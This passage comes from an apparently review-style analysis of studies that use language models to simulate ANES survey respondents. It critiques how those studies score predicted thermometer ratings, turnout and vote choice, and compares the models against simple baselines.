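| Only the coldest and warmest bands, in the right proportions | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| An equal share in every band | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 38%, 10%, 13%, 11% and 28% | 0.004 | 0.84 |

The score barely penalizes a model for missing a whole group of respondents. A model that places everyone in the coldest band leaves out all of the candidate's supporters, yet it scores 0.42 rather than close to 0. The formula multiplies each term by the model's share, Pᵢ, so a band that the model never uses adds nothing to the sum. The omission lowers the score only indirectly, because the model puts too many people in the bands it does use. If the human and simulated shares were swapped in the formula, the divergence would be infinite whenever the model missed a band that contained real people.

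The formula penalizes the opposite error heavily. A single prediction in a band where no human rating falls makes the divergence infinite and the score 0, unless the researcher adjusts the shares first. This is one reason to use wide bands, but they also hide errors within each band, so the same predictions can score higher because the researcher used fewer bands.

Picking a band at random for each person in the invented sample would score about 0.64, higher than any of the 24 ANES scores. Ratings in the real data may be distributed differently, so this doesn't prove that the language models did worse than random picking there. But the paper gives no baseline for ratings, not even random choice, so readers can't tell from its scores whether the models did better.

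The published scores are also too noisy to distinguish small differences. Adding examples appears to have raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score for Obama and lowered its score for Trump. But the Trump score fell by 0.06, less than its standard deviation of 0.099 over the three runs without examples.

### Predicting a rating from other ratings

The ratings in the profile help the model a great deal. A respondent who rates Pelosi and Ocasio-Cortez at 0 and Pence at 100 is almost certainly a Republican, so leaving party out of the profile withholds little information. The ratings also show how the respondent uses the scale. In the printed example, the respondent who put five very different public figures at 60 probably has no strong views about any of them or was clicking through the survey quickly. Either way, 60 is a good guess for the next name.

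A very simple way to predict a respondent's rating of Trump would be to copy their rating of Pence, his vice president. The printed example shows that the ratings of Biden and Trump can appear in the profile when someone else is the target. If the rating of Obama stays in the profile when Biden is the target, copying it would be a natural rule for Biden too. Each of these rules uses a single number and no knowledge of American politics beyond who worked with whom. A language model should have to beat them before its predictions count as evidence that it captures how people feel about the candidates. Zhao and colleagues did not test any such rule or fit a statistical model to the other ratings.

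Filling in one missing rating is a reasonable task in itself, because some respondents skip a name and an analyst may want to estimate what they would have answered. Argyle and colleagues' test with 12 ANES items had a similar design. But ordinary statistical methods can also estimate a missing rating, using data from respondents who did rate that person.

The score is a poor measure of how well the models used the detailed profiles. It compares only the overall distributions of predicted and human ratings, so a method that ignored every profile and drew its ratings from the human distribution would score nearly perfectly. To measure use of the profiles, Zhao and colleagues would have had to report the average error for individuals, or the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

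### The authors' caveats and newer models

Zhao and colleagues describe simulated answers as a tool for diagnosis and exploration, not a replacement for human data. They write that their scores measure statistical similarity and don't show whether a model reasons as respondents do or whether its answers measure what a question is supposed to measure. They also warn that models can exaggerate differences between groups. When a model predicts income from education, for example, the gaps between men and women or between races may be larger than in the real data. They want researchers to disclose any use of simulated answers.

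These warnings are sensible, but they concern how people should use simulated answers. They don't address the weak comparison with random choice or the participation score in the profile, both of which affect whether the ANES figures measure a model's knowledge of respondents.

The four models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and the revised version of the paper reports no others on ANES. Its only evidence on larger or reasoning-focused models comes from a survey of young people's tastes, where versions of LLaMA trained to reason step by step did 41% better than the standard model at 8 billion parameters but 23% worse at 70 billion. The newer models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested answered different ANES questions based on different profiles, so their results can't be used to update these scores.

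If the test were repeated with a current model, the result would be hard to interpret unless the participation score were removed from the profile. Newer models are much better at multi-step reasoning, so one could subtract the listed acts from the score and get most of the answers right without knowing any more than older models about who goes to political meetings.

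## Predicting whether people vote and for whom

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark tests neither turnout nor vote choice. Other researchers have tried to predict voting, but mostly only which candidate a voter chose. A model can predict turnout well and vote choice badly, or the reverse.

### Two questions behind one result

Let tᵢ be the probability that person i votes, and rᵢ the probability that she picks the Republican if she does. With survey weights wᵢ, the Republican share of the two-party vote is

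R = Σ wᵢtᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢtᵢ.

A forecast has to predict both whether each citizen will vote (tᵢ) and for whom (rᵢ). A typical test on ANES data is run after the election and includes only respondents who said they voted for one of the two main candidates. The researcher sets tᵢ to 1 for all of them, even though some nonvoters claim to have voted, and the model predicts only rᵢ.

Suppose an electorate has 100 people, and 50 prefer the Democrat and 50 the Republican. On Election Day, 30 of the Democrat's supporters and 35 of the Republican's vote, so the Republican wins with 35 of 65 votes, or 54%. Now suppose a model correctly predicts everyone's preference but can't predict who will vote. If we tested it only on the 65 voters, it would get every vote right and reproduce the result exactly. But that test requires a list of who voted, which nobody has until the election is over. If we applied the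 model to all 100 people before the election, it would predict a tie.

Prompts can also remove nonvoters. Some offer only two candidates' names, so every simulated respondent casts a ballot. Others allow "no preference", and the researcher drops those answers before computing the shares. But many people who prefer a candidate don't vote.

### GPT-3 and three elections

Research on simulated ANES voters began with GPT-3. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person profile for each respondent to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 studies. Each profile included the person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics and church attendance, and whether they discussed politics with family and friends. The 2012 and 2016 profiles also included state of residence and feelings about the American flag, which were not available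 for 2020.

The profile ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". Argyle and colleagues read off the probability GPT-3 assigned to each possible next word. They added up the probabilities of the words that referred to each major candidate (for Trump, these included "Donald" and "Republican") and ignored all other words. They counted a Republican vote if the Republican's probability was above 0.5, with no option for abstaining.

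| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, ANES respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Agreement with individual respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Agreement, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement, weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Agreement, independents who lean to a party | 85% | 87% | 89% |
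| Agreement, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The agreement figures are good, and the 2020 figure is the most informative because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019 and could not have contained the result. GPT-3's estimate of Trump's share of the two-party vote that year was 6 points away from the share among the people it was simulating, its largest error of the three years. But it was only half a point from his official share of about 47.7%. The choice of comparison therefore matters, since checking the model against election results alone would have made 2020 look like its most accurate year.

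The tetrachoric correlation looks more impressive than the agreement but adds little to it. It treats each yes-or-no answer as the visible side of a hidden leaning that varies continuously, and estimates how strongly the two leanings are correlated. If the leanings follow a bell curve and both the people and the model split evenly between the parties, the correlation r follows directly from the agreement A:

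r = sin(π(A − ½)).

Agreement of 85%, 87% and 89% gives 0.89, 0.92 and 0.94, almost exactly the published values. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of votes would be 2A − 1, where A is the proportion that agree, or 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78. Argyle and colleagues also report values of 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77 for Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa is useful when nearly everyone in a group votes the same way. GPT-3's predictions matched the votes of 97% of Black respondents in 2012, but kappa was only 0.31. Nearly all of these respondents had voted for Obama, so predicting Obama for everyone would have been about as accurate.

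### How much party and ideology explain

GPT-3 did best where the profile nearly determined the vote. A model needs little knowledge of American society to predict that a strong Republican will vote for the Republican. For pure independents, who lean to neither party, GPT-3's agreement in 2020 was close to a coin toss, and the tetrachoric correlation was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues point out that such people are hard to predict anyway, because they are the most torn between the candidates and the least interested in politics. That is fair, but a simulation could also teach researchers the most about these voters, because party identification doesn't help predict their choices.

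A natural baseline would predict that people vote for the candidate of the party they belong or lean to, and guess at random for everyone else. Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3 with other language models but not with this baseline. One of those models was nearly as accurate as GPT-3 despite having 6 billion parameters rather than 175 billion, which suggests that the task required little of GPT-3's additional capability.

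The researchers tested which parts of the 2016 profile mattered by removing one or two at a time and by trying each alone. GPT-3 could predict the vote from party alone or ideology alone, and party worked better. No single fact accounted for all of its accuracy. Adding state of residence or political interest made the predictions slightly worse.

Ideology predicts people's votes well, but far from perfectly. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression that predicts a Republican vote from ideology alone, on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. For ANES respondents, the pseudo R², which is 0 if ideology doesn't help and 1 if it predicts every vote, was 0.44. They then fitted the same regression to votes that OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated for an artificial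 population, using the ideology GPT-4o had assigned to each person. For these votes, the pseudo R² was 0.91 for the 2020 election and 0.75 for 2024.

The coefficients differ even more. In a logistic regression with coefficient β, one step to the right multiplies the odds of a Republican vote by e^β. The ANES coefficient of 1.53 therefore multiplies the odds by about 4.6 per step, while GPT-4o's coefficient of 7.76 for 2020 multiplies them by more than 2,300. The simulated electorate contained almost no liberals who voted for Trump and almost no conservatives who voted for Biden, whereas real electorates have some of both.

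### Reasoning in steps

Yu and colleagues arrived at this regression after trying to predict votes from profiles without ideology. That work also appears in an earlier paper by Yu, Weng and colleagues, *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (2024). They gave GPT-4o three kinds of prompt. The simplest contained the respondent's background and the year. A longer one added the parties' programs and the candidates' biographies. In the multi-step version, GPT-4o first placed the respondent on the liberal-conservative scale, then used that placement and the profile to choose a candidate. It could answer Democratic, Republican or no preference, and only the first two counted toward the share.

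| Trump's share of the two-party vote | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| ANES respondents | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 30.1% |
| Background, programs and biographies | 66.4% | 10.0% |
| The same, plus ideology inferred by GPT-4o | 48.4% | not tested |
| The same, plus the respondent's own ideology | 46.8% | 46.8% |

(The later paper describes the two low figures for 2020 as Democratic support, but by its own formula, and according to the earlier paper, they are Trump's.)

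Without information about ideology, GPT-4o's predictions were far off and always favored that year's winner, a pattern Yu and colleagues also noticed. A model given the year and little about the person may be defaulting to the election result in its training data.

In 2020 the multi-step method had no inference step. The 2020 file lacked some background items, so Yu and colleagues put the respondents' own ideology back into the prompt. They also report that the single-step prompt gave Trump 46.7% when it included ideology. The apparently large improvement in 2020 therefore came from the extra fact about each person, with no visible contribution from reasoning in steps. Even with ideology included, the error was 5.6 points, only slightly below GPT-3's 6.

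The 2016 result is better evidence for the method, since GPT-4o inferred an ideology for each person and came within a point of the true share. But it is unclear how much the result depended on party identification. Yu and colleagues list it among the ANES variables but don't say whether they kept it in the profile when they removed ideology.

They also judge the prompts by Trump's share alone, which can be right even when many individual votes are wrong. The share also leaves out people who expressed no preference. If 80 of 100 simulated respondents have no preference and the other 20 split evenly, Trump's share is the same as if all 100 had split evenly.

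The same prompts, applied to artificial populations built from census data, gave the right winner in 19 of 21 states for 2020, with an average error of 5.2 points in the vote share. The missing turnout step matters more here because Yu and colleagues compare the simulation with real election results. They count every artificial citizen with a preference as a voter, including the many who in reality would not have voted.

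### Adding past results

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, published a forecast before an election. They gave GPT-4o profiles of 6,571 respondents to the 2020 ANES. The profiles included age, ethnicity, gender, state, education, religion, marital status, occupation, income and attention to politics, but not party or ideology. They had each simulated respondent choose between the two main candidates in 2016, 2020 and 2024, then weighted the votes and added them up by state.

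GPT-4o alone predicted the wrong winner in 8 states in 2016 and 8 in 2020. The respondents' reported votes also gave the wrong winner in 8 states each year. That isn't surprising, because ANES doesn't design its sample to represent individual states. With 6,571 respondents, there are about 130 per state on average. Even a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so a model that reproduced every respondent's vote could still get close states wrong.

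To improve the forecast, Jiang and colleagues blended GPT-4o's share for each state with past results:

predicted share = h × historical share + (1 − h) × GPT-4o's share.

Jiang and colleagues blended the model's predictions with historical vote shares, adjusting the parameter h until the predicted winners matched the real ones as closely as possible. This reduced the errors to 2 states in each year. But the historical shares came from the 2016 and 2020 elections, the same two they were trying to reproduce, and they acknowledge that the blend was bound to beat the model alone.

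The 2024 forecast is a fairer test because the researchers completed it by October 30, six days before the election, using the 2020 respondents and a weight chosen earlier. GPT-4o on its own predicted the wrong winner in 6 states, and the blend did so in 2, Nevada and New Hampshire. Both correctly predicted that Trump would win. The blend gave him 309 electoral votes, and he won 312.

Assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would also have produced 6 errors, the same as GPT-4o. Assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2016 would have produced only one, Nevada. Nobody could have known in advance that 2016 was the better guide, but a forecast that mixes in both elections still has to be compared with them. Measured by the number of errors, the language model did not improve on simply reusing past results.

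### Right about individuals, wrong about groups

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) made a larger comparison of individual and group accuracy in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. They used every ANES respondent who reported a two-party vote and had a complete profile: 3,793 in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020. The profile gave race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. It left out the respondent's party, which they say would have made the task considerably easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each predicted every vote five times.

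Claude correctly predicted the vote of 82% to 85% of voters, and Llama 80% to 86%. In 2020 Llama, the smaller model, did slightly better than Claude (85.8% against 84.8%), but neither reached the 89% that GPT-3 achieved with party in the profile. The sets of respondents differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that the facts in the profile matter more than which model is used.

The table gives Claude's errors in percentage points. A minus sign means that Claude predicted too few Democratic votes.

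| Error in the Democratic share | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample (size of error, single run) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

In 2016 the share for the whole sample was almost exactly right because opposite errors, of 9 points each among men and women, canceled out. The simulated gender gap was about three times as wide as the real one. Llama's gender gaps were also too wide, at 2.3 to 3 times the real ones.

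High individual accuracy doesn't prevent this. In a group of n voters, let a be the number of Republican votes that the model predicts as Democratic, and b the number of Democratic votes that it predicts as Republican. Then

accuracy = 1 − (a + b)/n, and error in the Democratic share = (a − b)/n.

Every mistake lowers accuracy, but mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a group's predicted vote share. With 85% accuracy, the predicted share can therefore be exactly right or off by as much as 15 points. If Claude was as accurate for men in 2020 as for everyone, then out of every 100 men, it predicted a Republican vote for about 13 who voted for the Democrat and a Democratic vote for only about 2 who voted for the Republican.

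Repeating the question also doesn't remove errors that are consistently in one direction. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so using the majority answer changed almost nothing. Llama's answers varied more, but its largest group errors did not shrink significantly either.

Qi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the labels in the profile. When they told Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned all men to one candidate and all women to the other. Adding ideology and the other facts weakened this stereotype but didn't remove it. Removing gender from the 2020 profile cut Claude's largest gender error from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and removing education cut its largest education error from 10.9 to 3.9 points. Individual accuracy hardly changed. But removing race took Claude's predicted Democratic share among Black voters from within a point of the truth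 to 18.5 points too low, since nothing else in the profile explains why Black voters with moderate or conservative views mostly vote Democratic.

Telling Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its largest error for any racial group in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That error was for Native American voters, and its exact size is uncertain because there were only 89 of them. Claude had already predicted too many Democratic votes for this group, and the instruction made it predict even more. Qi and colleagues also altered Llama's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. This shifted its predictions for every group toward the Democrat and raised the error for the whole sample from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

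The study's shares are unweighted and describe the respondents, not the electorate. It includes no nonvoters, so it can test how well the models predict the choices of different kinds of voters but not whether people vote.

### Turnout as one item among twelve

Of these studies, only Argyle and colleagues asked a model whether ANES respondents had voted. Turnout was one of twelve items in their test of relations between survey answers in the 2016 data, in which GPT-3 filled in one missing answer at a time. The prompt was written as an interview, and the options for turnout were "yes" and "no". In the 1,782 cases with usable answers to every item, 87.1% of respondents said they had voted, and GPT-3 answered "yes" for 83.2%.

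The 4-point difference is small, but it tells us very little about how often GPT-3 matched individual respondents. With these two percentages, it could have agreed with anywhere from 70% to 96% of them. Shuffling its answers among respondents at random would give about 75% agreement, and answering "yes" for everyone would give 87%. Argyle and colleagues didn't calculate individual agreement in this test.

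The prompt may also have revealed the answer when turnout was the target. If it contained all eleven other answers, one of them was the candidate the person had voted for. Argyle and colleagues don't say whether they removed that answer.

To analyze how answers were related, the researchers merged turnout and vote choice into one variable. They measured the strength of each relation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for a perfect relation.

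| Relation of the merged vote variable to | ANES respondents | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Ideology | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Age | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Political interest | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Discussing politics | 0.11 | 0.20 |

GPT-3 got the broad order right, with party first and ideology second, though it understated the strength of both. The average difference across all pairs of items was only 0.026, but positive and negative differences cancel in that average, and individual pairs were off by up to 0.24. Because the variable combines whether people voted with whom they voted for, it doesn't show whether GPT-3 correctly related turnout to education or to interest in politics, which are among the most important relationships in a study of turnout.

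GPT-3 predicted the candidates' vote shares poorly in this test, giving 52% of its votes to "someone else", compared with 8% among respondents, and splitting the rest about equally between Trump and Clinton. It did much better on the same election when the only possible answers were the two main candidates. For the merged variable, it also failed to give a usable answer 24% of the time, more often than for any other item.

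### A turnout probability for each person

Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, also asked a model directly about turnout, but for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. Their profiles came from "Society of Distrust", a survey of 3,880 people designed to represent Czech adults. Each profile had ten facts, including age, education, district, household income and interest in politics. The model gave the probability that the person had voted and, separately, the probability that they had chosen each party if they voted. Multiplying the two gives each person's contribution to a party's total, as in the formula for R above.

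OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, assigned a zero probability of having voted to 61.37% of the respondents. GPT-4o-mini did so for 2.65%, and the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never did. The prompt wording may explain the smaller models' zeros, because each prompt ended with "I voted for", which implied that the person had voted.

Neruda and colleagues report that their best models predict the parties' vote shares with an average error of about 2.5 percentage points, similar to that of late pre-election polls. They don't report accuracy for turnout, which can't be inferred from the accuracy of the vote shares. For example, a model that predicts 45% turnout can produce the same vote shares as one that predicts 90%, because halving everyone's probability of voting halves both each party's expected votes and the total.

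GPT-4.1-nano's turnout predictions must still have been poor. Official turnout was about 65%. If the respondents voted at that rate, about 35% of them didn't vote. Even if the model gave all of those nonvoters a zero probability of voting, it also gave a zero to another 27% of the sample, who did vote.

The Brier score makes the comparison exact. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

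B = (1/n) Σ (tᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 if person i voted and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Each voter given a zero adds the maximum penalty of 1, so GPT-4.1-nano's score is at least 0.27. Giving everyone the same probability of 0.65 would score 0.23. The small model did worse than a single number applied to the whole country. That the larger models avoided zeros doesn't make them accurate, since a habitual nonvoter with a predicted probability of 0.95 is nearly as bad a miss.

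The same score would suit ANES. In 2016, self-reported turnout was 76%, so predicting 0.76 for everyone scores 0.18. A language model would have to score below that on a sample that includes nonvoters, using profiles that omit the chosen candidate. Validated turnout is about 60%, so a model tested against validated turnout would have to score below 0.24.

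## Predicting thermometer ratings

Researchers have tested models on ANES thermometer ratings as well as votes, but most asked for ratings of groups, such as Muslims or conservatives, rather than candidates.

### ChatGPT's ratings of eleven groups

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test and published its prompts in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES. The profiles were unusually detailed, listing the year, age, race or ethnicity, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. For each profile, the model rated 16 groups in a table, with a short explanation and its confidence for each rating. Repeating this 30 times per respondent produced about 3.6 million ratings. The comparison with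 ANES covers 11 social and political groups and no candidates.

The researchers considered this an easy test because language models are more accurate about the United States than about most other countries, ANES is one of the best-known US surveys, and both elections took place before ChatGPT's training ended.

Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups from coldest to warmest was largely right. But that margin is generous, because one standard deviation is about 20 degrees on these questions by the researchers' figures. A model could rate a group at 45 where people rated it at 60 and still be within it.

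They found larger errors when they separated the respondents by party and race. Simulated Democrats were warmer toward liberals and colder toward conservatives than real Democrats, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. These errors were often 10 to 20 degrees, but they partly canceled out in the overall averages, much as opposite errors for men and women canceled out in Claude's predictions of the 2016 vote. A researcher who relied on the simulated ratings would have concluded that Americans were more hostile to the other side than they were.

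### Too little variation

The simulated ratings also varied much less than the human ones, especially for racial and religious groups. Bisbee and colleagues measured uncertainty using only the first of the 30 answers for each respondent, so the smaller variation did not come from averaging.

The variance of a set of ratings has two parts:

total variance = variance between groups' averages + average variance within groups.

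A model can exaggerate the first part and shrink the second. In the invented example below, half the sample are Democrats, half are Republicans, and everyone rates conservatives.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' average rating | 35 | 25 |
| Republicans' average rating | 75 | 80 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 20 | 8 |
| Overall average | 55 | 52.5 |
| Overall standard deviation | 28 | 29 |
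| Share of variance explained by party | 50% | 92% |

The model's overall average and standard deviation are close to the human figures, although it makes the parties too different from each other and the members of each party too alike. When party has little to do with a rating, the exaggerated party difference cannot make up for the missing variation within parties. This may be why the shrinkage in variation was most visible in ratings of racial and religious groups.

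Low variance can badly mislead a researcher who uses a silicon sample to plan a survey, a use that Argyle and colleagues had suggested. Bisbee and colleagues imagine someone who wants to know whether affective polarization has increased since 2012, when partisans rated their own side 47.4 degrees above the other on average. The number of partisans needed is roughly

n = (4.29 × σ / δ)²,

where δ is the expected change in degrees, σ is the standard deviation of people's gaps, and 4.29 is the constant for a 99% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

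In the combined 2016 and 2020 ANES data, the change δ is 7.8 and the standard deviation σ is 31.4, so the researcher needs about 300 people. In ChatGPT's data, δ is 12.5 and σ is 16.1, and Bisbee and colleagues calculate that 33 people would be enough. The smaller standard deviation would by itself reduce the required sample from about 300 to about 80, and the exaggerated change accounts for the rest of the reduction.

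If the researcher trusts ChatGPT's silicon sample and interviews 33 real partisans, the chance of detecting the increase is below 30%, not 99%. Any significant result will also overstate the increase, because with so few people the measured increase has to be at least 11 degrees to reach significance, and the true one is 7.8.

### Who feels warmly toward whom

Political scientists more often want to know what kinds of people like a group than how much everyone likes it on average. So Bisbee and colleagues ran 22 regressions, one for each of the 11 groups in each of two years, that predicted a rating from all the facts in the profile. Each coefficient is the difference in rating that goes with one fact, such as having a college degree, when the other facts are the same.

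For 48% of the coefficients, the simulated and human values differed by more than chance would explain. In 32% of these cases, or about 15% of all coefficients, the sign also changed, so that a trait associated with warmer ratings among people was associated with colder ones in the simulation, or the reverse. Some of these reversals may matter little, since a coefficient near zero can easily change sign, and with thousands of respondents even a small difference can be statistically significant.

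The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Party was related to the ratings in the right direction but too strongly, and the coefficients for the other traits were much less accurate. The low variance also makes the simulated coefficients look very precise, so an analyst would have little warning that they were wrong.

### Different prompts and different months

To see which facts the model used, Bisbee and colleagues tried one prompt with only demographic facts and another with only political ones. The political prompt gave almost the same average error as the full prompt. Age, race, gender, marital status, education and income therefore improved the predictions very little once the prompt included someone's party, ideology, registration and interest in politics. Leaving out the political facts greatly increased the error for the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians,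 and Muslims, but made little difference for the other racial and religious groups.

Bisbee and colleagues also ran an earlier, simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were slightly less extreme than those from April, but the difference could have been due to chance. By July, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were somewhat colder. OpenAI had updated the model on June 25. They suggest that the company may have trained it to avoid expressing hostility, but outsiders had no way to check. Repeating the April study in July would have shown a less polarized country, even though no new people had been surveyed.

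The Democratic Party came first in the table, so when the model left out the column headings, the researchers' software treated the party's rating as a heading and lost it. In June this happened far more often for simulated Democrats and independents than for simulated Republicans. The researchers dropped the June ratings of the Democratic Party from their analyses.

### Correcting the averages with an earlier survey

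If a model's errors are similar from one survey to the next, a researcher could measure them in an old survey and allow for them in a new one. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, tried this with the same ChatGPT ratings. They divided respondents into Democrats, Republicans and independents, so each of the 11 rated groups had three averages to estimate for 2020, 33 in total.

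They first treated the simulated ratings as if real people had given them, and calculated confidence intervals in the usual way. These intervals should have contained at least 85% of the true ANES averages, but they contained one of the 33 (3%). The intervals were narrow because the simulated ratings varied little, and most were centered on the wrong value.

For the corrected version, Tan and Zrnic calculated the human average minus the simulated one for each of the 33 cases in 2016. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the corrected interval for 2020 is

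[s + Δ₁, s + Δ₂],

where s is the simulated average for 2020, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the limits that contain most of the 2016 errors. If the model usually rated groups too warmly in 2016, both limits are negative and the interval moves down.

The corrected intervals contained 97% of the true averages, but their median width was 29.8 degrees. A researcher cannot tell from an interval of 40 to 70 whether people feel warm or cold toward a group. If the standard deviation is 25 degrees, a random sample of fewer than ten real people would give an interval about as narrow. The method was designed for 85% coverage and exceeded it, so narrower intervals may be possible. It also depends on the 2016 errors being a fair guide to the 2020 errors, which would be hard to defend for a politician who has only just become well known.

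### Do real answers in the prompt help everyone?

Another way to reduce the errors is to put some real ratings in the prompt. Simmons and Savinov (2024) tested this in *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, using ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and 11 group thermometers. They took 4,397 respondents from 2016 and 2020 with no missing answers and grouped them by age, race, gender, income, education and party.

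In one experiment, the prompt included a demographic group's real average ratings of up to ten of the 11 targets, and the model predicted the rest. For example, it might learn how a group rates Muslims and Jews, and then have to predict its rating of Christians. In the other experiment, the prompt contained complete sets of ratings from two, four or six other demographic groups, chosen at random. Simmons and Savinov measured the error as

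E = (1/m) Σ |predicted rating − group's average rating|,

where m is the number of ratings the model had to predict.

Both kinds of help reduced the error overall, but not for everyone. The model was already more accurate for non-Hispanic white people, and its accuracy improved most for them. For non-Hispanic Black people, the error stayed about the same until the prompt contained around six of their group's own ratings, and then it rose. Sets of ratings from other groups barely reduced the error for Black or Hispanic people. The model was also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

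Simmons and Savinov suggest that random selection may be the cause. About three quarters of the respondents were white, so most of the examples came from white groups. This could explain the second experiment, but it explains the first poorly, because there the added ratings came from the same group the model was predicting.

Part of the difference may come from sampling error in the human data. The paper gives two counts of the demographic groups, 220 and 570, which work out to averages of about 20 and eight respondents per group. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the average of eight people is typically off by about 7 degrees, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors of that size. The errors would be larger for groups with fewer respondents.

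The study also compares the model only with group averages, so it cannot show whether including real answers in the prompt restores the missing variation between individuals or improves predictions for any one person.

### Adding people's own words

A profile reduces a person to a few categories, but ANES also records answers in respondents' own words. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) used these answers to build fuller profiles in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*. The benchmark has 11 kinds of test, uses 20 sources of human data and compares nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The authors' employer, the company Artificial Societies, funded it.

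From the 2020 ANES, they selected 512 people who had written or spoken at least 100 words in answer to open questions before the election. The models had to predict ratings of Jews, the police, transgender people and scientists. There were three versions of the profile:

- recorded demographics alone
- demographics plus what the person said they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates
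- all of this plus the person's statements about the country's most important problems.

To prevent leakage, the researchers removed a rating if the person's text might reveal it. This left 1,205 of a possible 2,048 ratings: 453 of transgender people, 432 of Jews, 230 of the police and only 90 of scientists. The precaution is sensible, but it changes who is in the test. People who bring up the police without being asked probably have strong feelings about them, and the filter removes their ratings. The 100-word requirement also favors people who have a lot to say about politics.

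The third version could not have served as a forecast, because ANES asked about the country's problems after the thermometer questions. Chidichimo and colleagues acknowledge this and call that version a reconstruction.

The paper reports no error figures for the three versions and no comparison with a simple baseline on these ratings, so it doesn't show whether people's own words helped.

The closest figures come from another part of the benchmark, in which 430 members of an online panel answered questions about judgment and economic choices. Chidichimo and colleagues scored errors from 0 to 1, so 0.01 would correspond to one degree on a thermometer. Adding the panel members' written descriptions of themselves reduced the error by 0.014 and 0.010 in two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 0.030 and 0.026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It increased the error by 0.013 and 0.018 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. If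 the same held for thermometer ratings, a person's own words would reduce or increase the error by only 1 to 3 degrees. But what someone says about Trump probably reveals more about their political feelings than a self-description reveals about their economic choices.

Simple baselines did very well where the benchmark reports them. On a personality questionnaire, Chidichimo and colleagues measured the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. This share was 38% to 70% for the nine models, averaged over the questions. It was about 5% for independent sampling, a baseline that draws on other people's real answers.

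The benchmark also tests order effects, but only by reversing the answers to one question, not by reordering questions or thermometers. In 2024, ANES asked some respondents how often they pay attention to politics with the answers listed in one order, and others with the list reversed. Among the 1,630 people in the test, reversing the list lowered the share choosing one of the end answers by 4.4 percentage points. It lowered that share by 0.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10.6 for Mistral Small, made no difference for Llama 4 Scout, and raised it by 0.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B. If about a fifth of people chose that answer, the human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so only Mistral's result looks clearly different from the human one.

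### Candidates in the 2024 election

Evidence about candidates mostly comes from questions other than thermometers. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined how well models predicted the favorability of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. They asked models what percentage of voters would rate a candidate favorably or unfavorably in an exit poll, then compared the answers with five national polls from July to October 2024. They did not simulate respondents or use ANES.

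*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes the dataset these predictions came from, which was collected by asking a set of models the same questions almost every day of the campaign. All nine model versions that gave usable answers overestimated Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Internet access did not consistently help. Individual answers could be quite different from these averages. For example, the paper quotes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer for September 23, which gave Harris 42%.

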